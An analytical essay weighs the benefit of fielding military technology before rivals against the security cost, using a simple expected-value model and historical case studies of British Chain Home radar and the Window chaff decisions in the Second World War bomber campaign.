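# When being first to deploy matters more than deploying securely in military technology

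## What has to be compared: the gain from speed and the cost of exposure

Armed forces that develop a new weapon, sensor or communications system have to decide when to field it, meaning when to give it to units for use in operations. Early versions usually have weaknesses, and an enemy who finds one may be able to read, jam, track, copy or take over the system. A government can field the system now and accept that exposure, or do without it while engineers fix the weaknesses. The speed-is-security thesis is that fielding a military technology before a rival does usually protects a country better than securing it first. Governments faced this choice over radar and cipher machines in the 1930s, and they face it now over drones and artificial intelligence (AI).

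### A strong claim and a weak one

The slogan covers several claims, some much bolder than others. The strongest is that speed nearly always matters more than security. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, came close to this in a November 2025 speech on weapons buying. According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he told officials and contractors that an "85% solution" in the hands of troops today is "infinitely better" than an "unachievable" perfect one still in testing. Two months later, a Department of War (2026) memorandum on military AI also ranked the risk of delay above the risk of imperfection.

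Hegseth's comparison is a little too easy because the alternative is a version that will never arrive. The hard choice is between a flawed system now and a sound one in a year or so, and his remark doesn't settle it. He also promised to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is roughly the chance of wasting money or buying the wrong thing, and operational risk is the chance that troops in the field come to harm. That trade makes sense if the worst result of a hasty purchase is a disappointing product. But if the system has a weakness that an enemy can use, the hasty purchase increases operational risk too.

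Critics have tried to spell out what must be true for the strong form to hold. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attributes to AI companies and officials the view that every month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. He opposes that view and writes about AI regulation in general, not the fielding of weapons, but the three assumptions he finds in it also apply to weapons: the lead has to last, the safeguards have to cause appreciable delay, and the country has to end up safer on balance.

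The weak form of the argument is only that delay does harm and that planners underestimate how much. This is much easier to defend, and even people who distrust the rush for speed accept it. According to a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, slow programs can produce equipment that is out of date on arrival. This happened with the F-22 fighter, which combined requirements from the 1980s with technology from the 1990s. According to the same commentary, speed was also essential in getting mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy was killing hundreds of US troops a year.

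Allied governments endorsed something close to the weak form in June 2025. Under NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), members aim to integrate a new product generally within 24 months of identifying a need, including about 12 months for testing and integration after finding a candidate. They accept "some acquisition and procedural risks", but they keep the testing and plan to award badges to products that pass both it and security vetting. So a government can hold the weak form and still refuse to field an insecure system, as long as it counts the resulting delay as a loss.

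*Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig's report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Danzig says that a lead may deter attacks but not accidents, and that rivals nearly always acquire the technology soon afterwards, often with lower safety standards. Most of his worry is about accidents and unforeseen interactions between complex systems. Only the part about sabotage concerns weaknesses that an enemy exploits on purpose.

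### First to invent, first to field, first to field widely

"Being first" can refer to several different achievements. A country can be the first to invent a weapon and never field it. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years, fired projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests, and cancelled the program in 2021 because of barrel wear, power demands and cost. The article also covers Germany's "wonder weapons" of the Second World War. Germany fielded the V-2 ballistic missile and the Me 262 jet fighter, which could do things that ordinary weapons could not, but they came late and took resources from conventional arms that would probably have helped Germany more.

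In the 1970s many people doubted that GPS satellite navigation would work, and at the start of the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. The large gain came later, when nearly every US military vehicle, aircraft and missile carried it. By then the military had also begun to worry about depending on it too much.

The thesis is about fielding, and the value of fielding a system first depends heavily on how widely a force uses it. Wide use multiplies the benefit, but it also gives the enemy more sets to capture, leaves more sets to repair if a weakness is found, and produces more units that have forgotten how to operate without the system. NATO's members say their own difficulty is in fielding, because new products appear faster than the alliance can buy and integrate them.

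### Faults that need no enemy and flaws that do

A reliability fault is a defect that makes a system fail without any enemy action, as when a radio dies in the rain. A security flaw is a weakness that an enemy can exploit. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts the ordinary job of programming "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by chance, with security work, where an opponent makes them go wrong at the worst moment. Schneier's 2001 foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering* draws the same contrast and adds that the adversary will try again and again.

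*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system, and describes a fault as dormant until it causes an error. A security flaw can therefore stay dormant through any number of trials and exercises if nobody in them imitates an enemy well enough to trigger it.

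Much of the case for early fielding rests on learning from use, in which developers hand over a system, collect complaints, fix it and repeat. This works well for reliability faults, because soldiers notice when a radio dies and complain. But the enemy is more likely than anyone else to discover a security flaw and has every reason to keep it quiet, so months of apparently smooth service are weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

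Anderson and Needham's findings also complicate the case for waiting. The protocols they wrote about, which computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions, may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers still routinely found errors in well-known ones years after publication. If years of public scrutiny left errors in protocols this small, another year in the laboratory may not make a radar or a drone secure.

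### Silent compromise

Enemies can intercept and read what an early system transmits, jam it, or use its signals, or just its noise, to find it and home in on it. They can also capture or steal an example, then copy it or study it for weak points. If the system runs on software, they can break in and alter or disable it.

These threats differ in how soon the victim finds out. Operators usually notice jamming quickly, because the screen fills with clutter or the link drops, and a missile that has homed on a transmitter leaves wreckage. An intercepted message still arrives on time, and the sender has no sign that anyone else has read it. Copying and software intrusion can also go unnoticed for years. If the user does not notice that an enemy is exploiting a flaw, and therefore does not repair it, the result is a silent compromise.

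Attackers work hard to hide which weaknesses they can exploit, and *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why. A tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a technique for disabling missiles before launch, such as the one the United States allegedly developed against North Korea, may stop working once the North Koreans understand which weakness it uses. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter boats or find some other countermeasure. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret. The fear proved justified, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

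In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program named CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. But after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been intercepting Soviet air defense communications. Green and Long suggest that it could risk this because new procedures and encryption would have been expensive and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist a major overhaul. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues more generally that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when it is doubtful that the rival can counter it.

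This is bad for the side with the flaw, because an enemy has the most reason to hide its knowledge of the weaknesses that side could repair most cheaply.

### The comparison in symbols

Suppose a secure version of a system is m months away. Let b be the monthly benefit of having the system while the rival can neither match nor counter it, and let T be the lead time, the number of months that this advantage lasts. Waiting for the secure version then forgoes

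b × min(m, T)

where min(m, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Once the lead would have run out anyway, further waiting loses no more of it. Fielding now has an expected cost of

p × c × X + R

where p is the chance that the enemy exploits the system, c the harm per month while this goes on, X the number of months before the user notices and stops it, and R the retrofit bill, the cost of repairing or securing systems already in service. Economists have published fuller models of the same choice, but this one is enough to show where the argument turns.

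Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units of military value. Let b = 10, m = 12, T = 8, p = 0.5, c = 15 and R = 20. The gain from fielding now is 10 × 8 = 80. If exploitation is detected after 2 months, the expected cost is 0.5 × 15 × 2 + 20 = 35, so fielding now is worthwhile. If it is detected after 24 months, the expected cost is 0.5 × 15 × 24 + 20 = 200, so fielding now is not worthwhile. The gain and the expected cost are equal when detection takes 8 months.

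| Invented example | Exploitation lasts 2 months | Exploitation lasts 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from fielding now | 80 | 80 |
| Expected cost of fielding now | 35 | 200 |
| Net result on average | +45 | −120 |
| Net result if the enemy never exploits the flaw | +60 | +60 |
| Net result if the enemy does exploit it | +30 | −300 |

The length of the wait also matters. If the secure version were only three months away, the gain from fielding now would fall to 30, and waiting would be better even with quick detection. So the thesis is most plausible where security would take a long time to achieve and a compromise would be detected early.

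The formula's omissions do not all favor one side. It treats the later version as fully secure, which makes waiting look better than it is. It also assumes that the lead shrinks even before the device is deployed, which is right if the rival is building the same device independently. But if the rival will start work on a countermeasure only after meeting the device in battle, waiting postpones much of the advantage instead of destroying it, and 80 overstates the loss from delay.

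The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the lead ends. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads, assuming that nobody would match its skill in miniaturization for a generation. The Soviets soon matched it, and their heavier missiles could carry more warheads each. Each side could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. An estimate of b in that case would therefore have to include some negative years at the end.

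The quantities are also related. If Green and Long are right about what attackers hide, a small R will tend to come with a long X, so a low repair cost is less reassuring than it looks. R also grows with dependence. Danzig, in a report for CNAS, cites the insecurity of digital networks as evidence that regaining control late is extremely costly, perhaps impossible, compared with building control in at the design stage.

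The comparison also depends on who makes the estimates. Supporters of the weak form believe that planners underestimate the harm from delay. The law professor Scott Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, gives reasons to expect the opposite mistake. Military competition rewards early adoption under uncertainty, while most of the harm from errors falls on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians rather than on the institutions that buy the systems. Both mistakes seem possible, perhaps in the same ministry, and I see no general rule for which is larger.

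### Why past cases are hard to judge

History is hard to use for this comparison because nobody can observe how a war would have gone if the other choice had been made. A historian who credits an early system with saving a city has to estimate how the city would have fared without it, or with a better version a year later.

Outcomes are a poor substitute for that estimate. In the right-hand column of the table, fielding early is a bad bet, yet half of the governments that took it would finish 60 units ahead. They would probably credit their own good judgment. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists this habit of crediting success to skill and blaming failure on circumstances among the biases that favor new weapons. More broadly, it argues that people hear little about innovations that were not worth the trouble. Radar and the atomic bomb, meanwhile, became standard lessons of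 the Second World War, although scholars still debate how much each contributed to the victory.

Secrecy makes the record more lopsided. Sullivan notes that classification keeps performance data from outsiders, and that institutions reward stories of success. His example is the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, where the number of targets identified rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. The increase in speed is easy to state, but the systems' accuracy is unknown and hotly disputed.

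The harm done by waiting can be just as hard to see. People who die because a device is still in testing seldom appear in accounts of that device, so a record of fielded systems will miss them. Undetected compromises do leave evidence, but usually in the attacker's files, which may not be opened for decades, if ever. Until they are, a finding that early fielding did no harm remains provisional.

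## Britain fields an imperfect radar chain, 1935 to 1940

In 1934 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had no reliable way to find enemy bombers before they reached their targets. Its fighters intercepted only two of every five attackers in that year's air defense exercise, according to *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026), an essay on the scientists who worked with the RAF. A government committee estimated that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of bombers flying at 250 miles per hour, which meant detecting them about seventy miles from the coast. Britain was testing concrete mirrors that collected the sound of engines, but they usually detected aircraft only about five miles away, which gave a little over a minute's warning.

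Britain's radar stations were crude, but they met the need in time for the German air attacks of 1940. Cortes recommends that American policymakers take the same approach of fielding something workable and improving it later, as does Lynch (2019) in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*.

### How an echo gives a position

A radar transmitter sends out a short burst of radio energy, called a pulse, and then falls silent while a receiver listens for an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from an object at a distance of

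r = c × t / 2

where the division by two allows for the journey out and back. Watson-Watt (1945), in *British Radar in WW2*, gives the working rule: each mile of distance adds about ten microseconds (millionths of a second). Robert Watson-Watt was the government radio scientist who led the British work. In one photograph from a trial in July 1935, an echo arrived after 92 microseconds, so the aircraft was about nine miles away.

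Operators read the delay from a cathode ray tube. A spot of light started across the screen whenever a pulse left the transmitter, and a returning echo briefly deflected it, making a notch in the line. The farther along the line the notch appeared, the farther away the aircraft was. The British stations sent 25 pulses a second, so successive notches nearly overlapped and the operator saw a single notch moving slowly along a scale marked in miles.

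The stations found an aircraft's bearing with crossed receiving aerials, one set running north-south and the other east-west. The echo's direction determined which set received it more strongly. The operator turned a dial that compared the two signals until the echo vanished from the display, then read off the bearing. To find the aircraft's height, the operator compared the echo in two aerials at different levels on the tower.

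Watson-Watt put the radar's accuracy at about one mile in range, two degrees in bearing at 100 miles, and 1,500 feet in height once an aircraft was within 60 miles. Two degrees at 100 miles is about three and a half miles to either side. This was accurate enough to bring a fighter pilot within sight of the enemy by day, but not at night.

### From Daventry to a coastal chain

In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could destroy aircraft. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it could not. But Wilkins remembered a 1932 Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, and the two men proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead. Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he released more money.

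On 26 February 1935 the team set up a receiver in a field near Daventry, in the English Midlands, and a Heyford bomber flew through the signal from a BBC short-wave transmitter. They had arranged two aerials to cancel the direct signal, so the reflection from the bomber moved the trace on the screen. The test showed that an aircraft reflected radio waves, but it could not measure the aircraft's distance because the BBC signal was continuous.

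Pulsed equipment followed within months at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast. On 24 July it tracked an aircraft out to 34 miles. The operators also worked out from the echoes alone that three other aircraft had appeared and that one had left the formation. The government backed a chain of coastal stations that September and approved £60,000 for the first five in December. It wanted these working by August 1936, but even with a crude design they began full-time operation only in 1938.

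According to *Radar Personalities*, the RAF ordered twenty more stations in August 1937, and about 25 were in place when war broke out in September 1939. Cortes and Lynch both put the number in place at 20. The chain, known as Chain Home, cost roughly £10 million.

Watson-Watt thought the work could have gone faster. At a meeting on 12 June 1936, Winston Churchill, then out of government, asked him whether progress was as quick as possible, and he said it certainly was not. In his memoir *Three Steps to Victory* (1957), quoted in Glueckstein (2022), he blamed the Air Ministry for trying to run its normal machinery faster "instead of setting up abnormal machinery to meet a highly abnormal need". He wanted more realistic testing as well as faster procurement. His list of urgent matters at the meeting included direction-finding and sound-detection systems that, as far as he knew, nobody had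 tested in anything like wartime conditions.

### The "third best" rule

Watson-Watt made his best-known statement on the subject in another memoir, *The Pulse of Radar* (1959): "Give them the third best to go on with". He added that the second best comes too late and the best never comes. He called this the "Cult of the Imperfect" and admitted that he had followed it unconsciously at first, so it is partly a description after the fact.

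In practice, the rule meant building with existing radio parts and methods. The first experiments used a wavelength of about 50 meters. The team shortened this to avoid interference from commercial broadcasts, and the operational stations worked at 20 to 30 megahertz, or 10 to 15 meters. Waves of that length need very large aerials. *The Chain Home radar system* (Neale, 1985) describes steel transmitting towers 360 feet high and wooden receiving towers 240 feet high at the standard east coast station.

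Better radar would have come too late for the daylight Battle of Britain. Sets using wavelengths of ten centimeters or less could form a narrow beam with a small aerial, but the first British one flew in February 1941, months after the battle had ended. The crude chain also helped Britain develop these sets. In spring 1939 the government invited some ninety physicists to study the working stations and find out what they lacked. According to Watson-Watt, they saw at once how urgently the RAF needed shorter waves, and some of them then developed the necessary transmitter.

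The formula in the previous section gives every month of possession the same value, which fits this case badly. Chain Home was worth little in the quiet winter of 1939 and a great deal the following summer. A delay of a few months could therefore have made almost no difference or lost Britain almost all of the benefit, depending on when it fell, and nobody in 1935 knew when the radar would be needed.

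Watson-Watt mostly gave up performance, though, and the thesis concerns security. The clearest sacrifice of security was weaker protection against jamming. Planners originally intended each station to have four frequencies, with separate towers for each, so that it could switch when an enemy jammed one. They later settled for one main frequency and one standby. Neale nevertheless considers Chain Home well equipped to deal with likely countermeasures.

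### What Chain Home did badly

Each station's fixed aerials sent pulses out to sea over a fan about 100 degrees wide and could not track bombers once they had crossed the coast. The Observer Corps, spotters with field glasses and telephones, then had to follow them from the ground, which was difficult in cloud. Watson-Watt maintained that he would have chosen this "floodlighting" even with a narrow beam available, because a beam measuring one formation could miss the others. His argument is reasonable, though he was defending his own design.

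Height readings were poor, and RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that errors in height and strength occasionally put British pilots in danger. Estimates of aircraft numbers could be worse. Watson-Watt wrote that operators learned to count formations of up to 150 aircraft to within about 10 percent, but Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, his official despatch as head of Fighter Command, reports that the estimates were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. Dowding is probably the better guide to their quality in 1940 because he had to send up fighters based on them.

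Echoes from low-flying aircraft reached the receiver both directly and by reflection from the ground or sea. Reflection inverted the wave, so at shallow angles the two versions nearly canceled each other and the aircraft escaped detection. Signal strength varied roughly with the square of the aircraft's height, so at the same distance an aircraft at 500 feet returned about a sixteenth of the signal of one at 2,000 feet. According to Dowding, the stations failed altogether below 1,000 feet.

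Shorter waves reduced this problem. From 1939 the RAF added smaller stations, called Chain Home Low, with a shorter wavelength and rotating aerials. Dowding says they had a range of about 30 miles and gave very good bearings, but could not measure height accurately. This was an unusually easy retrofit because the RAF could install the new stations beside the existing chain without rebuilding it.

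### The Dowding system

A radar station by itself could only give warning of approaching aircraft. In 1936, before any of the coastal stations was ready, the RAF began practicing interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, as if it already had radar warning. By the end of the year, Cortes writes, the RAF was confident of intercepting 90 percent of daylight raids that kept to a constant height.

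A trial with a real station in 1937 went much worse. The controllers received too many reports, some contradictory, and while they struggled to direct the fighters, Dowding could hear the bombers passing overhead. The arrangement now called the Dowding system addressed this problem. All the radar stations telephoned their reports to a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff discarded surplus reports, tried to separate friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and sent the resulting tracks by direct telephone line to every headquarters concerned.

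At each headquarters, plotters moved counters across a large map. The counters came in three colors, one for each five-minute period, and the plotters removed them after 15 minutes so that nobody acted on an old position. Group commanders decided which sector should meet a raid and how many fighters to send. Sector commanders then chose the units and guided them by radio. They also had to track their own fighters, so selected aircraft transmitted automatically for 15 seconds every minute while ground stations took bearings on them.

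Fighters could therefore wait on the ground until they had a target, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on constant patrols. Dowding says the system grew by successive steps over about four years. That slow growth strengthens the case for fielding early, because an excellent radar delivered in the spring of 1940 would have left only weeks to build and practice using the rest of the system.

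One part of the system was insecure by choice. Controllers gave orders in a simple spoken code, in which "Angels 18" meant a height of 18,000 feet. Dowding realized that the Germans might work it out, but pilots could not look up a complicated code in the air. The Germans did work out some of the signals and learned the height of British patrols from them. When Dowding suspected this, he changed the code so that "Angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters arriving to dive on a patrol found British fighters above them. In this case, the British noticed the exploitation quickly and could fix the flaw with very little effort.

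The worst early failure was a friendly-fire incident on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war. A false report of aircraft off the Essex coast sent up Hurricanes from North Weald, and British defenders mistook some of them for German aircraft. Spitfires from Hornchurch shot down two of the Hurricanes, killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop. The incident became known as the Battle of Barking Creek. A common explanation is that a radar station reported aircraft inland, behind it, as being out at sea, though accounts differ.

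This was a reliability fault, and it was discovered at once, months before the German air force attacked in strength. Dowding says the filter room's most difficult and most important task was telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. During 1940 a device that gave British aircraft a distinctive echo became generally available, and he found it "of the greatest value".

### Germany's better set

Germany also had radar in 1939, and its Freya set was in most respects a better design than Chain Home. Freya used a much shorter wavelength, so its aerial was small enough to rotate and to transport. Its range was about 75 miles, close to the average of 80 that Dowding gives for Chain Home, although Chain Home could reach nearly 200 in the best conditions. Chain Home could also at least attempt to measure height, which Freya could not do properly. But Germany had only eight Freya stations operating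 when the war began, with wide gaps between them.

Germany's few radars were still useful. On 18 December 1939 German radar detected a formation of 22 Wellington bombers approaching the north German coast, and fighters shot down more than half of them. But Germany in 1939 lacked a continuous radar chain and a national organization to act on its reports.

*Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (Clark, 1997) argues that the British and German air forces arrived at radar independently and for different reasons. Britain feared bombers above all, while Germany expected to do most of the attacking and had less need of a defensive chain. It is therefore too simple to say that Germany lost by waiting for perfection.

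### Why German countermeasures failed in 1940

The Chain Home towers were visible from the French coast, and anyone with a suitable receiver could detect the 25 pulses they sent each second. In the summer of 1939 the Germans sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* along the British coast to investigate, but its crew failed to establish what the towers were for. Accounts differ on whether they heard the pulses. One explanation is that they mistook them for interference from the electricity grid. British engineers had synchronized the stations to the grid to keep them from interfering with one another. German specialists had identified the system by the summer of 1940, but the RAF had already been practicing with it for two years.

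German units also tried to jam the stations from France in 1940, apparently without much effect. Operators could change frequency or narrow the band the receiver accepted, with some loss of sensitivity.

Bombing came closer to succeeding. In August 1940 the Luftwaffe severely damaged three stations in southern England. The towers stayed standing because the blast passed through their open steelwork, and the east coast stations had reserve equipment. Dowding reports that the worst-damaged station took about a month to repair but was working at reduced efficiency in about half that time. On 15 August Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, doubted there was "any point in continuing attacks on radar sites", because he believed none had gone out of action.

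Göring's mistake was lucky for the British. The stations were large, fixed and easy to find, and a longer campaign against them might have opened a serious gap. Dowding describes similar luck at the fighter airfields, where the Germans changed targets before they understood how badly they had damaged communications and ground organization.

Later in the war, the Germans used Chain Home's transmissions to detect aircraft. Their Klein Heidelberg system had six receiving stations on the continental coast that picked up British pulses after they had bounced off aircraft. It transmitted nothing itself, and the Allies did not learn of it until well after the Normandy landings of June 1944. The fixed, regular broadcasts of Chain Home's original design made this possible, but Klein Heidelberg came too late to affect the battle of 1940.

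### How much radar contributed to the victory

Clark, a US Air Force major, calls radar's "pivotal role" in the Battle of Britain a myth of the war. He describes Chain Home as "a dead end technology with serious shortcomings", but credits the British with skillfully combining it with an innovative command and control system. But according to an editor's introduction to Neale's article, Chain Home was the best general warning system Britain could have built at the time, and waiting for newer technology would have left the country without a warning system when war began. Both views can be right, because a technology with no long-term future can still be useful for five years.

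Radar does not deserve all the credit. Churchill wrote that the battle "was fought by eye and ear", because radar was in its infancy and the Observer Corps supplied most of the information about raiders flying overland. Some historians also doubt that the air battle alone prevented an invasion. RUSI's *The Battle of Britain Debate* traces this argument to 1958, when Duncan Grinnell-Milne gave the principal role to the Royal Navy. Two years later the official naval historian, Stephen Roskill, stressed Germany's lack of adequate sea power. If they are right, radar may have been vital to Fighter Command but not the reason Britain escaped invasion.

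Dowding's account is hard to reconcile with the argument in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategic Misfortunes* that the Luftwaffe was never likely to win. He called the situation "critical in the extreme" and reported that most of his squadrons had become little better than training units, fit only to attack unescorted bombers. He also wrote that radar's warnings were vital and could not have been obtained by any other means. Dowding had helped to create the system and was hardly neutral, but Adolf Galland, who later commanded the German fighter force, had no such stake in it. He described radar and fighter control together as an extraordinary British advantage that Germany never managed to offset.

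Lynch makes the more modest claim that without Chain Home, the Luftwaffe might still have failed to break Britain's will or capacity to fight, but would probably have destroyed more fighters on the ground and dropped more bombs on cities. Even with Chain Home, the RAF had no effective defense after the Germans switched to night bombing, until airborne radar and better ground sets arrived in 1941. The night campaign killed more than 23,000 people.

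## Radar secrets spent and betrayed in the bomber war, 1942 to 1945

By 1942 the two air forces had swapped roles, with RAF Bomber Command attacking German cities by night and Germany using radar to direct guns, searchlights and fighters against the bombers. Britain had three devices that might cut its losses or improve its bombing. Window was metal foil that blinded German radar but was very easy to copy. H2S, a radar that showed crews the ground in the dark, depended on a component that Britain badly wanted to keep secret. Monica warned crews of a fighter behind them, but the fighter could also receive its signal.

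Security in these cases mainly meant secrecy. Once bombers carried a device over Germany, the enemy would sooner or later find it in a wreck or a field. But delay was also dangerous, because Bomber Command was losing about 5 percent of its aircraft on a typical raid. At that rate, a crew had roughly one chance in five of surviving thirty raids, compared with nearly two in three at a loss rate of 1.5 percent.

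### How foil strips blind a radar

A thin metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates when a pulse reaches it and returns an echo far stronger than its size would suggest. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns and searchlights and helped controllers guide fighters, worked at around 500 megahertz, a wavelength of about 60 centimeters, so the strips had to be about 30 centimeters long. Jack Furner, a wartime bomber navigator, said at a seminar that 2,000 strips of Window gave the same echo as a heavy bomber (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 2003).

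The strips fell slowly, so each bundle still showed up as a false aircraft on German radar screens after the bomber had flown on. Furner cited an estimate that just over 700 bombers dropping Window would have looked like 11,000. At one bundle a minute from each bomber, that estimate is consistent with false echoes lasting about fifteen minutes. The strips needed no electronics, so anyone who picked one up could measure it and cut more.

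### Why Britain held Window back

Britain's Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that the foil would also blind the radar on night fighters, including British ones. In May the air minister and senior commanders postponed using it. Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, feared what German bombers might do if they used foil too. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense, later shared this fear.

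*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, reports that Window was already common gossip in the RAF and had even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumor that the trials had failed. In October 1942 an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. The scientist Henry Tizard argued that this removed the last reason to wait, but Douglas still feared that British use would provoke German use.

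German scientists had tested the same strips under the name Düppel, and Germany held them back for the same reason. For more than a year, each side could blind the other's radar but chose not to.

Bomber Command, which stood to gain most from Window, did not push hard for it at first. At a meeting in November 1942, its representative suggested that sending bombers over the target in a dense mass was already disrupting the defenses. Furner described Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as unwavering in wanting Window. But Henry Probert, Harris's biographer, told the same seminar that he had found no sign of firm support in Harris's papers before April 1943.

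By March 1943 the Air Staff attributed 70 percent of bomber losses to night fighters, and about half of those to fighters under radar control. It therefore expected Window to save 35 percent of the aircraft Bomber Command was losing to enemy action. That figure assumed that a fighter without radar guidance would shoot down nothing, which Webster and Frankland call an astonishing defect in the argument. A meeting on 2 April recommended using Window from 1 May, although factories had been making too little of it, and in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use again, until after the invasion of Sicily.

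Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Bomber Command lost 858 aircraft, while the Germans lost about 27 bombers. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that if both sides had used Window, Britain would have saved 230 bombers and Germany 16. On 15 July Morrison still objected, and Churchill took personal responsibility for going ahead.

Waiting had brought some benefit. Furner said Fighter Command dropped its opposition once it had evidence that an improved night-fighter radar could distinguish aircraft from foil. The threat had also shrunk. In June 1943 the Air Ministry halved its estimate of the largest long-range bomber force Germany could send against England, to between 75 and 100 aircraft. German bombers began dropping foil in October 1943 and used it in a damaging raid on the Italian port of Bari that December, but they achieved little with it against England.

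### Hamburg and the German recovery

Bomber Command first dropped Window on the night of 24/25 July 1943, when it sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. Searchlights swung aimlessly, gunners fired almost at random, and British listeners heard German controllers and pilots losing track of the attack. Twelve bombers did not return. The raids of the following days and nights started enormous fires and killed more than 40,000 people, mostly civilians.

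Window saved between 28 and 36 aircraft on its first raid, depending on the loss rate used for comparison. Bomber Command had lost 6.1 percent of its aircraft on the previous six heavy attacks on Hamburg, and the same rate on 24 July would have meant 48 losses instead of 12. The lower estimate uses the usual loss rate of about 5 percent. Most of the bombers carried seven men, so Window probably kept between 200 and 250 airmen from death or capture that night. An Air Ministry paper written two days later put the saving at 78 aircraft, which its own figures do not support. It also claimed that Window saved 49 aircraft over Essen on 25 July, where its loss rates imply about 14.

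| Night (1943) | Target | Aircraft sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24/25 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27/28 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29/30 July | Hamburg | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
| 2/3 August | Hamburg, in thunderstorms | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 17/18 August | Peenemünde, in bright moonlight | 597 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 31 August/1 September | Berlin | 622 | 47 | 7.6% |

The Germans began to recover within three days. During the second Window raid on Hamburg, controllers stopped trying to direct each fighter to one bomber. They broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the bomber stream and left the pilots to find their own targets. The foil even helped the Germans a little, because it was thickest where the bombers were.

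In another new tactic, called Wild Boar, fighters flew over the burning city, where pilots could see bombers against the fires and searchlights. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, quotes a German radar operator who flew this way over Berlin in August. His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time, and he recalled that "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." After a third costly raid on Berlin in early September, Harris left the city alone until the longer nights of winter.

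By then German controllers were also sending twin-engined fighters into the bomber stream on its way to and from the target. These fighters were beginning to receive a new radar, SN-2, which used a different frequency, so strips cut for the old radars had much less effect on it. By Furner's figures, Bomber Command lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against Berlin between November 1943 and March 1944. This loss rate of about 6 percent was higher than before Window was introduced, but Berlin was a longer and harder trip than Hamburg, and losses would probably have been higher still without Window.

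Window also interfered with British radar. British fighters hunting over Germany carried an older radar that was very susceptible to it. By late summer 1944 the interference was so bad that the RAF was convinced the Germans were jamming these sets. It retuned all of them in the group that supported the bombers, but this did not help because the Germans were not jamming them.

### An advantage that can be spent only once

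Harris's official despatch described the same pattern over the whole campaign, with losses falling sharply when Bomber Command introduced a new jamming device and rising again as the enemy countered it. This had happened the previous winter with Mandrel, which jammed German early-warning radar, and Tinsel, which drowned out fighter controllers with noise. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, British losses fell from around 5 percent in December 1942 to a low of 3.3 percent by early spring, then gradually climbed.

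As the first section noted, its simple formula overstates the cost of delay when the enemy starts adapting only after meeting a device. Window was largely such a case, and its total benefit over the war was roughly

S + g × (E − t)

where S is the one-time gain while the enemy is surprised, g is the monthly gain that remains after he adapts, t is the month of first use and E is the month when the war ends. Waiting w months then costs only g × w, provided that the surprise is still available and just as large.

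Bomber Command's records allow a rough estimate of the two parts. During the Battle of the Ruhr, the campaign from March to July 1943 that preceded Window, Bomber Command lost aircraft on 4.7 percent of its sorties. In the 33 main raids on Germany between 24 July and mid-November, it lost 695 aircraft in 17,021 sorties, or 4.1 percent. If losses would have continued at the Ruhr rate without Window, it saved about 105 aircraft in those months. About 60 of those were saved in the four Hamburg raids, which made up less than a fifth of the sorties. On the other raids, the loss rate was only about a third of a percentage point below the Ruhr rate.

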